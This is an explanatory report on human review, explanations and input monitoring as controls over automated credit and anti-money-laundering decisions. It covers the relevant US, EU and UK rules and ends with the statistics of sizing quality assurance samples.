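# Human review, explanations and input monitoring as controls on automated decisions in finance

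## Automated decisions in finance and the three controls on them

An automated decision in finance is a decision on a customer, application, payment or alert that software makes by itself, or makes unless a person steps in. Lenders use such software to approve or refuse credit, and payment firms use it to block transfers that look fraudulent. Banks use it to flag transactions that may be money laundering, and sometimes to close the resulting alerts. The software may use artificial intelligence or only fixed rules and ordinary programmed logic. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, counts both in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

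A program that misreads payslips harms every applicant who submits one until somebody notices, whereas an underwriter who misreads a single payslip harms only one. Firms use three controls to catch such errors: people review some of the decisions, the system gives those reviewers explanations of its decisions, and the firm compares live inputs with the development data, which is the data it used to build and first test the model.

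The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the results of a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 196 firms that answered, 86% use AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Most of the detailed findings come from 105 fuller responses and describe those firms, not the sector. Among the 105, 80% had deployed AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of several steps with some independence), mostly to support decisions that staff make. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. The question covered only agents, and a conventional credit score can refuse an applicant with no agent or person involved, so these figures do not show that people make nearly all the decisions. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's reading of the results, notes that controls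 were stronger before deployment than after it. Firms widely reported human approval and vendor checks before launch, but much less often reported continuing monitoring and periodic review.

### A loan and an alert, from input to outcome

Someone applies online for a loan of £1,000. The lender's software collects the applicant's income, existing debts and payment history. The payment history comes from a credit bureau, a company that pools such records. A model turns these data into a score representing the estimated probability that the applicant will default, or fall seriously behind on payments. The software compares the score with a cut-off and approves or refuses the loan within seconds. If it approves, the lender finds out over the next year or more whether the borrower pays.

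The cut-off depends on the lender's possible gain and loss as well as the risk of default. Suppose the lender earns £60 if the borrower repays and loses £700 if the borrower defaults. If the probability of default is p, the loan is worth making when 60 × (1 − p) is greater than 700 × p, which means p must be below 60/760, or about 7.9%. The software therefore refuses an applicant with a 10% probability of default, although nine in ten such applicants would repay.

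The second case starts with a transaction. *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022), a thesis supervised jointly by Delft University of Technology and the Dutch bank Rabobank, describes "smurfing", the splitting of a large criminal sum into small ones. Each member of a group deposits an amount M early in the week and forwards it to the same account abroad at the end of the week. With X members, that account receives M × X every week, and no single deposit attracts notice. To detect this pattern, a bank can set a rule that raises an alert when more than 90% of the deposited money moves to another account within seven days.

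In Vis's account, a simple manual check then removes the alerts that look legitimate. Experienced analysts investigate the rest, and the last step is deciding whether to report the case to the national financial intelligence unit, the agency that analyses such reports and forwards the ones it confirms to law enforcement. The recorded outcome, such as closed, escalated or reported, is the alert's disposition. When a bank automates dispositions, software does some of these steps. Monitoring of non-cash payments for laundering mostly happens after the money has moved, so the bank is deciding what to do about a completed transaction, whereas a fraud system that blocks a payment has to act before the money leaves.

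### Rules, statistical models and language models

The smurfing rule is a condition written by a person, and anyone can read it to see why an alert arose. But the rule is blunt, and a launderer who forwards the money on the eighth day avoids it.

A statistical model uses past cases to work out how much weight to give each input, and returns a probability or a ranking. A credit model learns from old loans whose repayment the lender knows. A money-laundering model seldom has such reliable outcomes to learn from, since its examples are usually old investigations labelled with the analysts' conclusions. *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, a position paper from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, calls this supervised learning and considers it effective where past investigations left clear results. But it concedes that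 banks have filed many weak reports defensively, and suggests that banks grade their old reports before training models on them. Otherwise a model learns to repeat the defensive reporting as well as the sound judgments. Unsupervised methods look for patterns without labels, which makes them suited to unfamiliar kinds of crime. The Wolfsberg Group recommends combining both methods with rules.

A language model is trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Given a customer's file and earlier correspondence, it can draft a summary or recommend how to resolve a case. The Wolfsberg Group proposes using such models to show investigators which signals led to an alert and to suggest what to look at next. Prose output is convenient for analysts, but its accuracy is hard to measure because a fluent summary may contain a false statement. Respondents to the UK survey listed inaccurate outputs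 among the main risks of generative AI.

### False positives and false negatives

In both cases, a positive is something the system flags as bad, either a likely defaulter or a suspicious transaction. A false positive is something it flags wrongly, and a false negative is a bad case it fails to flag.

| | Loan application | Money-laundering alert |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | The lender refuses someone who would have repaid. The applicant goes without the loan or pays more elsewhere, and the lender forgoes the interest. | The system flags a legitimate transaction. Analysts spend time on it, and the customer may face questions or restrictions on the account. |
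| False negative | The lender approves someone who defaults. The lender loses money, and the borrower has a debt and a damaged credit record. | Laundering raises no alert, or someone wrongly closes the alert. Victims of the underlying crime bear the harm, and the bank risks a penalty. |

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

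Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the bank widens its smurfing rule from seven days to ten, it catches launderers who spread their transactions over a longer period, but it also flags more people who were only paying rent. Precision is the share of alerts that are truly suspicious, and recall is the share of truly suspicious cases that raise an alert. A bank can calculate precision from the alerts it has investigated. Recall also requires the number of cases it missed, and the Wolfsberg Group's definition counts only known instances of suspicious activity. A bank may therefore have high recall on known cases while still missing the unknown ones.

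The meaning of "truly suspicious" also varies. Vis calls an alert a false positive if the transaction did not turn out to be money laundering, but such a transaction can still deserve a report. The Wolfsberg Group asks only whether the activity was suspicious, which is closer to what a bank can judge and has to report.

### Why the errors are hard to see

For loans, the simplest difficulty is that results arrive late. A loan isn't in default until the borrower misses payments, and many borrowers who will default pay on time at first. A lender that waits a year for results will have made another year of decisions with the same model.

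Refused applicants pose a worse problem, since they leave no repayment record with the lender. Suppose the software approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants. If 3% of those approved default, the lender eventually counts 210 false negatives. If 15% of the 3,000 refused would have defaulted, 450 refusals were right and 2,550 turned away people who would have repaid. The lender's own records don't distinguish these two groups, so it can only estimate the number of wrong refusals, even though they outnumber the false negatives in this example.

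Errors in detecting money laundering are even harder to find. Customers will probably call if the bank blocks a genuine payment, and fraud victims usually complain, but a launderer the system missed won't report the mistake. Vis notes that many of these models can be difficult or even impossible to test against outcomes, because there is no list of truly unusual transactions to compare with the ones the system picked.

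The authorities could supply part of the answer by telling banks which reports led them to a crime, but in the United States they mostly have not. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law enforcement agencies largely did not record how they used the reports, so FinCEN could not give banks comprehensive feedback. The Justice Department has since carried out both of the audit's recommendations, and its next annual report on the subject contained more statistics. GAO (2024) still found no comprehensive collection of financial crime data across agencies.

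According to FinCEN's latest figures, institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025. Of the investigations that the criminal arm of the US tax authority opened, 11.7% originated from a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law, and 89.3% of those came from a suspicious activity report. Roughly one investigation in ten therefore began with such a report. A bank would want to know what share of its reports began or helped an investigation, which these figures don't show. FinCEN also cites a survey in which 91% of users found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, but warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. Users could also find the data valuable even if a great many reports were useless. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank hostile to the reporting system, accuses FinCEN of unlawfully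 withholding data that an evaluation would need.

Closed alerts get less scrutiny than reports because law enforcement never receives them. If an analyst or program wrongly closes an alert, normally nobody outside the bank learns of the mistake.

### Where each control acts

Referral comes first, with the system sending a case to a person before the decision takes effect. The EDPS considers oversight most important at this stage because the reviewer can still prevent the harm. A lender with a cut-off near 8% might refer every applicant between 6% and 10%. The underwriter could then approve a sound applicant with an unusual employment history or spot a forged payslip. Referral misses mistakes that the system makes with high confidence. If a typing error turns an income of £24,000 into £2,400, the score may be so poor that the software refuses the application without anyone seeing it. The EDPS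 warns that even a system that detects its own uncertainty may carry on unless its designers gave it an explicit way to hand the case to a person. Referral also does little except delay the decision if the underwriter always agrees with the system, and people tend to accept a machine's recommendations (automation bias).

Quality assurance reviewers check a sample of decisions already made. Because a random sample is drawn regardless of score, it can include mistakes the model made with high confidence and indicate how common they are. The review comes too late to prevent a mistaken refusal, though the lender may reopen the case. It also covers only the group of decisions being sampled. A sample of closed alerts excludes transactions that never raised an alert, so banks also do below-the-line testing, which reviews activity that fell under the alert threshold. A reviewer of a recent loan can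 establish that the income was wrong or that the decision broke policy, but cannot tell whether the borrower will default.

Explanations help people review both alerts and loan decisions. The reason for an alert is plain when a rule produces it, but a machine learning model may have combined several factors and trends. The Wolfsberg Group holds that investigators always need to know why an alert arose. If an explanation attributes most of a poor loan score to an income of £2,400, the underwriter has a reason to check the payslip. An explanation is useful only if someone reads it, and it covers only the inputs the model had. If the applicant starts a better job next month and the form has no field for that, even a perfect explanation of the score will leave it out.

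Input monitoring covers every case, including those that no person reviews, and does not have to wait for outcomes. Suppose an update to the lender's website starts putting monthly income into the field for annual income. Recorded incomes drop sharply within a day, and a comparison with the development data will show the drop long before the first affected borrower could default. The comparison does not identify which decisions were wrong. It can also miss a decline in the model's accuracy, because the same income may come to mean a higher risk of default (relationship drift) with no change in the incomes themselves. It also does not reveal a fault that was in the development data from the start, because live data with the same fault will match.

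Some errors can pass all three controls. A lender may refuse a good applicant even when the data are accurate, the decision follows its policy, the explanation is correct and the inputs are steady.

### Who does the checking

Banks commonly divide responsibility among three "lines of defence", which are groups of staff, separate from the three controls. The first line is the business itself, including the underwriter who takes referrals and the analyst who reviews alerts. The second line is the compliance and risk staff who check the first. The Wolfsberg Group describes this line as including a model risk team, which tests a model's data, assumptions and thresholds, and an assurance team, which examines whether controls follow the bank's policies. The third line, internal audit, examines the whole arrangement, including alert handling.

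The division is meant to stop people from assessing their own work. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule that would apply this principle to the testing of anti-money-laundering programmes. According to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, neither the officer in charge of the programme nor that officer's staff would generally count as independent enough to test it. FinCEN also accepts in the proposal that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.

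Independent review takes time. The Wolfsberg Group complains that overlapping reviews stretch the introduction of a new monitoring model from weeks to months, while criminals change their methods. Its members are the banks under review, so they have an interest in lighter checks, but the complaint has some support elsewhere. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants from regulated firms said second-line caution may delay AI projects, though they disagreed about whether that much caution was right. Several also doubted that validators could keep trying to understand the inner workings of increasingly complex models, and wanted more weight on testing and monitoring what the systems do.

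## What regulators require of firms that automate decisions

Some of the rules on automated decisions are law, others are guidance that a firm can depart from without penalty, and many choices are left to the firm. In the United States, the main text on checking models is guidance. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, issued it on 17 April 2026. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve's covering letter, numbered SR 26-2, replaces SR 11-7, the general guidance of 2011, and SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on models that support anti-money-laundering work.

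### The US guidance on models

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) concerns "model risk", the potential for financial harm from decisions that rely on a model. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for failing to follow it. In a footnote, however, they keep the power to act when poor management of models leads to a breach of law or to unsafe or unsound banking. A bank that never checks its credit model therefore breaks no rule in the guidance, but the agencies can still act if this leads to reckless lending.

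The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. The earlier figure was $1 billion, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Orrick. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models.

The definition of a model has also narrowed to complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules with no such theory behind their design or use, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition would normally cover a statistical credit score but not the smurfing rule, although a bank that chose the rule's 90% and seven-day limits by statistical analysis might have to treat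 it as a model. A language model that drafts alert dispositions is excluded. One monitoring system can contain all three, and the agencies refer the bank to its own risk management and governance for the excluded parts.

The agencies describe the aim of monitoring and leave the method open. The bank evaluates whether a model still performs as expected after changes in products, clients, market conditions or the relevance of the data. How often it does so depends on the type of model, the supply of new data and the model's materiality, meaning how much business depends on the model and what the bank uses it for. If performance has declined, the bank may adjust the output by hand, recalibrate the model or rebuild it. One way to monitor a model is to compare live inputs with development data, but the agencies prescribe no statistic for this comparison.

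Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what later happened. If a model gave 2,000 borrowers a 5% probability of default, about 100 of them should default. If 180 do, the bank has to decide whether the gap calls for action, using a threshold it sets itself. The agencies accept that the approach depends on what data exist, which matters for refused applicants and closed alerts because the outcome is usually missing.

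Interpretability is mentioned once, as an option for validators who cannot usefully assess a model's theoretical construction. They may find it more practical to use interpretability measures or to benchmark the model against others. This helps validators but does not entitle the underwriter handling a referral to an explanation of the score.

The agencies put more weight on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. These experts need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. But the agencies now say the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank is organised. Orrick calls this a notable shift, because SR 11-7 dealt in detail with separate reporting lines, pay and validators' authority to challenge developers.

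The revision of the federal guidance dropped several specific techniques, including early warning metrics and override analysis. Override analysis is the study of cases in which staff departed from the model. If the loans that underwriters approved against the model's recommendation perform well, the model is probably missing something the underwriters can see. Banks can still do this analysis, but the guidance has lost one of the few places where it connected human review with model testing.

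The 2021 money-laundering statement has no replacement. It had clarified how banks should categorise their monitoring systems, when testing was duplicative and how they could update systems quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring. The OCC announced in the same bulletin that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including the kinds SR 26-2 excludes.

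### Generative and agentic systems

The OCC partly filled that gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI. The title follows a September 2026 executive order under which federal agencies call AI "super intelligence", so the framework also covers ordinary chatbots and document tools.

Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the framework's four illustrative risk tiers. The critical tier includes real-time credit decisions and the release of payments held for suspected fraud. The next tier down includes AI-assisted underwriting and the disposition of money-laundering alerts, and its profile has a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene in practice. A human "in the loop" would instead review and approve each output, such as a referral,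 before it takes effect. The OCC's example therefore does not assume that a person approves every closed alert.

Where a bank's risk assessment relies on human review, the OCC warns against reducing that review to "a nominal click". Reviewers need the skills, the information and the authority to reject or stop what the system is doing, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring advise banks to keep records of approvals and interventions, which can help show whether the oversight was effective. These records would need careful interpretation, because a reviewer who approved all 1,000 recommendations may have had an excellent system or may not have checked them.

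The framework also treats activity outside a system's approved purpose as a possible control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework's tiering method scores whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough to meet legal duties such as sending notices to refused borrowers.

None of this binds a bank. The wording is mostly "may" and "could", as *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (Mayer Brown, 2026) points out, and the tiers carry no fixed controls. The OCC and the FDIC have also made it harder for examiners to issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding of a problem that the bank must correct. Since 2 November 2026, such a finding has required either an actual breach of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for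 material financial risk. A weak review process might meet neither condition. Examiners can still ask about it. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that they were already raising AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations by July.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or say how to request them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade body America's Credit Unions, explains that citing internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must also relate to factors that the scoring system scored.

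The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for an adverse action. It does not require a particular number, but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders usually send standard phrases, or reason codes, which they have to derive from the model's score. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes a passage that gives two older purposes for the duty: lenders who know they must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and applicants learn where their credit is weak.

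A notice can also expose an error, but not reliably. If the applicant whose income of 24,000 went into the system as 2,400 had applied to an American lender, the notice might give "income" as a principal reason for the refusal. An applicant who knows that the income was sufficient may well call the lender. But the official interpretation does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can lawfully omit the figure of 2,400. An applicant who was less sure of qualifying would probably accept the refusal.

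The CFPB had tried to make the duty stricter for machine learning. In a 2022 circular to enforcement agencies, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, it took the position that a lender must give specific reasons even when its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify them accurately. In a second circular, in 2023, it said that lenders could not rely on the checklist of reasons on its sample form when none of them accurately described the decision. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

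The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation but left the statute and the regulation in place. Regulation B still requires specific principal reasons and has no exception for complex models. A lender could now argue more freely about how closely a stock phrase must fit its actual reasons, but the text of the regulation, as well as the withdrawn circular, would count against it.

A larger revision of Regulation B followed in April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three core changes: the CFPB removed liability for disparate impact, narrowed the rule against discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programmes run by for-profit lenders. None of the three concerns notices of refusal. Disparate impact arises when a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily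 on a protected group. Suppose a model refuses one ethnic group twice as often as another because of where applicants went to school. That pattern could previously support a claim without proof of intent. Now a neutral factor breaches the rule only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour a group.

Supporters say the change returns to the statute's wording and makes compliance more predictable. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) supports the change but notes that the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over home loans and that state laws remain in force. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). For unsecured loans and credit cards, lenders now have one fewer federal reason to compare their model's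 refusals across groups.

Colorado is moving the other way. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct inaccuracies. The applicant in the example would then see the figure of 2,400. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

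### Solely automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on contract or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. This review happens at the applicant's request, so applicants who don't ask for it may not get it.

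In December 2023, the Court of Justice limited how far a lender could avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee handle applications after they are scored. The case, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), involved a German credit bureau that had supplied a score to a lender, which then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the bureau would not count as having made a decision and the lender could not explain the score. Because the case concerned a score passed from one firm to another, it does not settle how much an employee must contribute when a lender scores its own applicants.

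In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court ruled on how firms must explain automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court read this as a right to an intelligible explanation of which personal data the firm used and the procedure and principles it actually applied to them. Handing over a complex formula would not satisfy this duty, but telling the applicant how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

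The EU requirement goes further than the US notice. "Income" would be an acceptable reason under Regulation B, whereas an EU lender might have to explain that an income above a certain level would have led to approval. Both rules require an explanation for the customer, but not for the underwriter or the fraud analyst.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act does address the reviewer. It classifies AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Its list of high-risk uses also doesn't include banks' systems for monitoring money laundering. Firms therefore have far more duties when they refuse a loan than when they block a payment or close an alert.

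Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, here the lenders that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must monitor the system's operation, though a bank can satisfy that duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

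The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A lender can find the date that applies to it in the Act as amended, not in the 2024 text.

In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue that the Act only partly supports what lawmakers hope to get from oversight. By their account, lawmakers hope that people will correct errors and bias, that somebody will be answerable for the result, and that a person will take individual circumstances into account. The weaknesses they identify include how the Act divides duties between provider and deployer, its lack of provisions on organisation and on how long oversight should last, and the risk that explanations make reviewers trust the system too much. They still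 consider a human safeguard preferable from the regulator's point of view. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has run an experiment on whether trained reviewers correct biased credit recommendations.

### When human involvement is meaningful

The UK has moved away from the EU's general restriction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that allow most significant automated decisions, provided the firm informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it is made without "meaningful human involvement". A lender whose underwriter approves every recommendation within seconds would therefore struggle to argue that the safeguards do not apply.

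The EDPS offers a fuller definition in its paper on oversight, although it disclaims any legal interpretation. It calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions and is more than a procedural formality. It calls oversight effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. A firm could use job descriptions and training records to show on paper that its oversight is meaningful, but it would need evidence about what happened to the decisions to show that the oversight is effective.

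The EDPS also proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the firm should treat the system as if it decided alone and apply oversight accordingly. One of its examples is a tool that Durham police used to grade suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers formally decided between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. A bank whose analysts close almost every alert that the software recommends closing is in much the same position.

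### Money-laundering controls

Data protection law does little to prevent money-laundering alerts from being wrongly closed, because Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person subject to the decision, who in this case is the launderer. The legal pressure on banks comes from anti-money-laundering law, which requires them to monitor customers and report suspicions, and from penalties when supervisors find that they have not done so.

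The European Banking Authority reported in July 2025 that more than half of the serious compliance failures in its supervisory database involved improper use of compliance technology. It blamed poor implementation on a lack of expertise and oversight. The figure is a share of reported failures, so it does not measure how often such tools fail. *Automating Financial Crime Compliance*, a review by the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, cites the figure alongside several fines.

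The Dutch central bank fined the online bank Bunq €2.6 million in August 2025, partly for weak follow-up on monitoring alerts, and Bunq has reportedly objected. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Metro Bank £16.7 million in November 2024 because the bank's system had failed to monitor more than 60 million transactions worth over £51 billion. The FCA also fined Starling Bank almost £29 million after the bank discovered that since 2017 it had screened customers against only a fraction of the sanctions list. More careful review of alerts might have helped Bunq, but it would have done little for Metro or Starling, because the missing transactions and names produced no alerts to review.

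Courts have also criticised excessive caution. In the *Tonzip* case, a shipowner refused to unload cargo after screening alerts suggested a link to a sanctioned person. The shipowner was responsible for investigating the alerts, and the English Commercial Court found the refusal speculative because the shipowner had not properly considered documents that suggested otherwise.

### Principles or prescriptive rules

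The US agencies defend broad principles by arguing that a practice that suits one bank may be ineffective at another that has different risks or uses the same model differently. According to Orrick, industry feedback and OCC commentary indicated that banks, especially small ones, had been applying SR 11-7 more rigidly than intended. The OCC had to explain in 2025 that it did not require community banks to validate their models every year. Detailed rules also cost small banks relatively more, and Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that the agency wants all its banks to be able to take advantage of AI. Supervisors that prescribe technology can also be challenged in court. In 2022, Bunq won a case against the Dutch central bank's ban on its use of AI for monitoring.

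Those who want more detail reply that flexibility leaves difficult questions to firms that benefit from answering them leniently. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an article in American Banker, criticizes the April guidance for leaving bankers to deal with agentic AI by themselves. The EDPS says that if lawmakers rely on simple assumptions about how people supervise machines, the resulting legal duties may be too unclear or too limited to protect anyone.

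Fixed numbers would not obviously solve this. If every bank had to review 5% of the alerts its software closes, a bank that closes 200 a month would check ten, too few to reveal anything but a very common error. A bank that closes 200,000 would check 10,000, perhaps far more than it needs. A stronger rule would require each bank to state the error rate it will tolerate and show that its sample could detect a higher one. That would keep the numbers flexible and still give examiners something to test. SR 26-2 would allow a bank to work this way, but a bank that declines breaks no enforceable standard.

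### Sample sizes and error rates

Neither the US model guidance nor the European laws set a sample size for reviewing automated decisions or an error rate that a firm may accept. The OCC publishes a handbook on sampling, but for its own examiners. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider has to declare that level in the instructions without having to meet a legal minimum. The division between law, guidance and the firm's own choice looks like this for each control:

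| Control | Binding | Guidance | Left to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Human intervention on request after significant, solely automated decisions (EU and UK). Competent overseers for credit scoring (AI Act, once its duties apply). | The OCC's considerations for generative and agentic systems. Effective challenge of models under SR 26-2. | Which cases to refer, how much time reviewers get, how many completed decisions to check |
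| Explanations | Principal reasons for refusing credit (US). Meaningful information about the logic (EU). Output that overseers can interpret (AI Act, once its duties apply). | Interpretability measures for validators under SR 26-2 | The method of explanation, and in most cases whether alert analysts get one |
| Input monitoring | Relevant and representative input data for credit scoring (AI Act, once its duties apply) | Ongoing monitoring under SR 26-2 | The statistic, the threshold for action and the frequency |

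The choices in the last column can affect how many errors a bank accepts. A bank that closes 50,000 alerts a year and tolerates a 1% error rate accepts up to 500 wrong closures a year. At 0.1%, it accepts up to 50, but needs a much larger sample to show that it has met the target.

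## How many decisions to sample and what a clean sample proves

A bank whose software closes 50,000 alerts a year can't reinvestigate them all, but it can review a quality assurance sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. The conclusion it can justify depends on how many decisions it sampled, how it chose them, and whether its reviewers can recognise mistakes.

The OCC's handbook for examiners, *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), sets out a procedure that a bank can also use, because the statistics are the same whoever draws the sample.

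### Judgmental and statistical samples

Examiners pick cases that look risky for a judgmental sample and pick cases at random for a statistical one. One of the handbook's hypothetical examples has 100 commercial loans on which the bank may wrongly be counting unpaid interest as income. Examiners take all four loans in the two riskiest categories and ten from each of the other two. They find the error in five of the 24, including all four of the riskiest. They may report that result, but they may not conclude that about 21% of the 100 loans have the error, because they deliberately favored risky loans when choosing the sample.

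A judgmental sample works well for finding errors when the bank knows where they are likely to be, but only a statistical sample can show how common they are. If an examiner uses the statistical sample size but picks the cases by hand, the sample is still judgmental.

Some lenders must use both random and risk-based samples. Fannie Mae's *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) applies to lenders that sell home loans to Fannie Mae, a large US mortgage buyer. Each month, they must draw a random sample and add loans they consider risky. They calculate their defect rate from the random sample, which the added loans cannot replace. For the random sample, the lender reviews either 10% of its loans or a statistically valid sample with 95% confidence and 2% precision.

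### Decisions to make before the draw

The bank starts by defining the population and the period. For automated closures, the population might be every alert that the software closed without human review between January and June. The result then applies only to those alerts. If the bank replaced the software in April, it has two populations, and a good result for one would not be evidence that the other is sound.

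Berkovic's *AML Quality Assurance*, a guide from a compliance software vendor, recommends sampling closed alerts rather than escalated ones, because escalated alerts already get a second look and sampling them can't reveal wrong closures. The guide also describes a 2026 FinCEN case against the broker Canaccord Genuity, in which a new employee chose filters by trial and error to shorten a 50,000-line daily report. A random sample of what that employee reviewed would have missed everything the filters removed.

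Next, the bank decides what counts as an exception, meaning a sampled decision that the reviewer finds to be wrong or against policy. The method requires a yes-or-no question, such as whether the income recorded for a loan matches the payslip. "Did the borrower default?" would be a poor question, since a borrower can default on a sound loan or repay a careless one.

The bank also needs a rule for counting violations. In one of the OCC's examples, examiners check 230 mortgages against three laws. One loan breaks the credit-reporting law, and another breaks both that law and the law on settlement procedures. The examiners count violations of each law separately, because a combined rate would not help them judge compliance with any one law. In another example, they want to know how many loans have any appraisal violation, so a loan with two violations counts once.

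The severity of errors also matters. Berkovic advises banks to score a wrong decision differently from a correct decision with poor notes. In a self-assessment worksheet, Fannie Mae (2025) asks lenders to confirm that they have a target defect rate for at least the most severe defects, and a documented reason for it.

The last two choices are the tolerance rate and the confidence level. The tolerance rate is the error rate the bank wants to show it does not exceed. The OCC's examiners usually set it below 10%, and lower still where errors could do more harm. A bank that accepts no errors must still choose some small rate, because only checking every decision can show that there are none.

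In the handbook, the confidence level is at least 90%. At 95% confidence, a sample of the right size would come out clean at most one time in twenty if the true error rate were at or above the tolerance rate. A clean sample does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the tolerance, because that probability also depends on what the bank knew about its software before it drew the sample.

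### The size of a sample with no exceptions

Suppose a share p of the closed alerts is wrong. One alert drawn at random is right with probability 1 − p, and n alerts drawn at random are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. With p set to the tolerance rate and C to the confidence level, the bank needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

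n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence and a 5% tolerance, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the bank reviews 59 decisions. For a 1% tolerance it is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the bank reviews 299. The OCC gives these sizes:

| Tolerance rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
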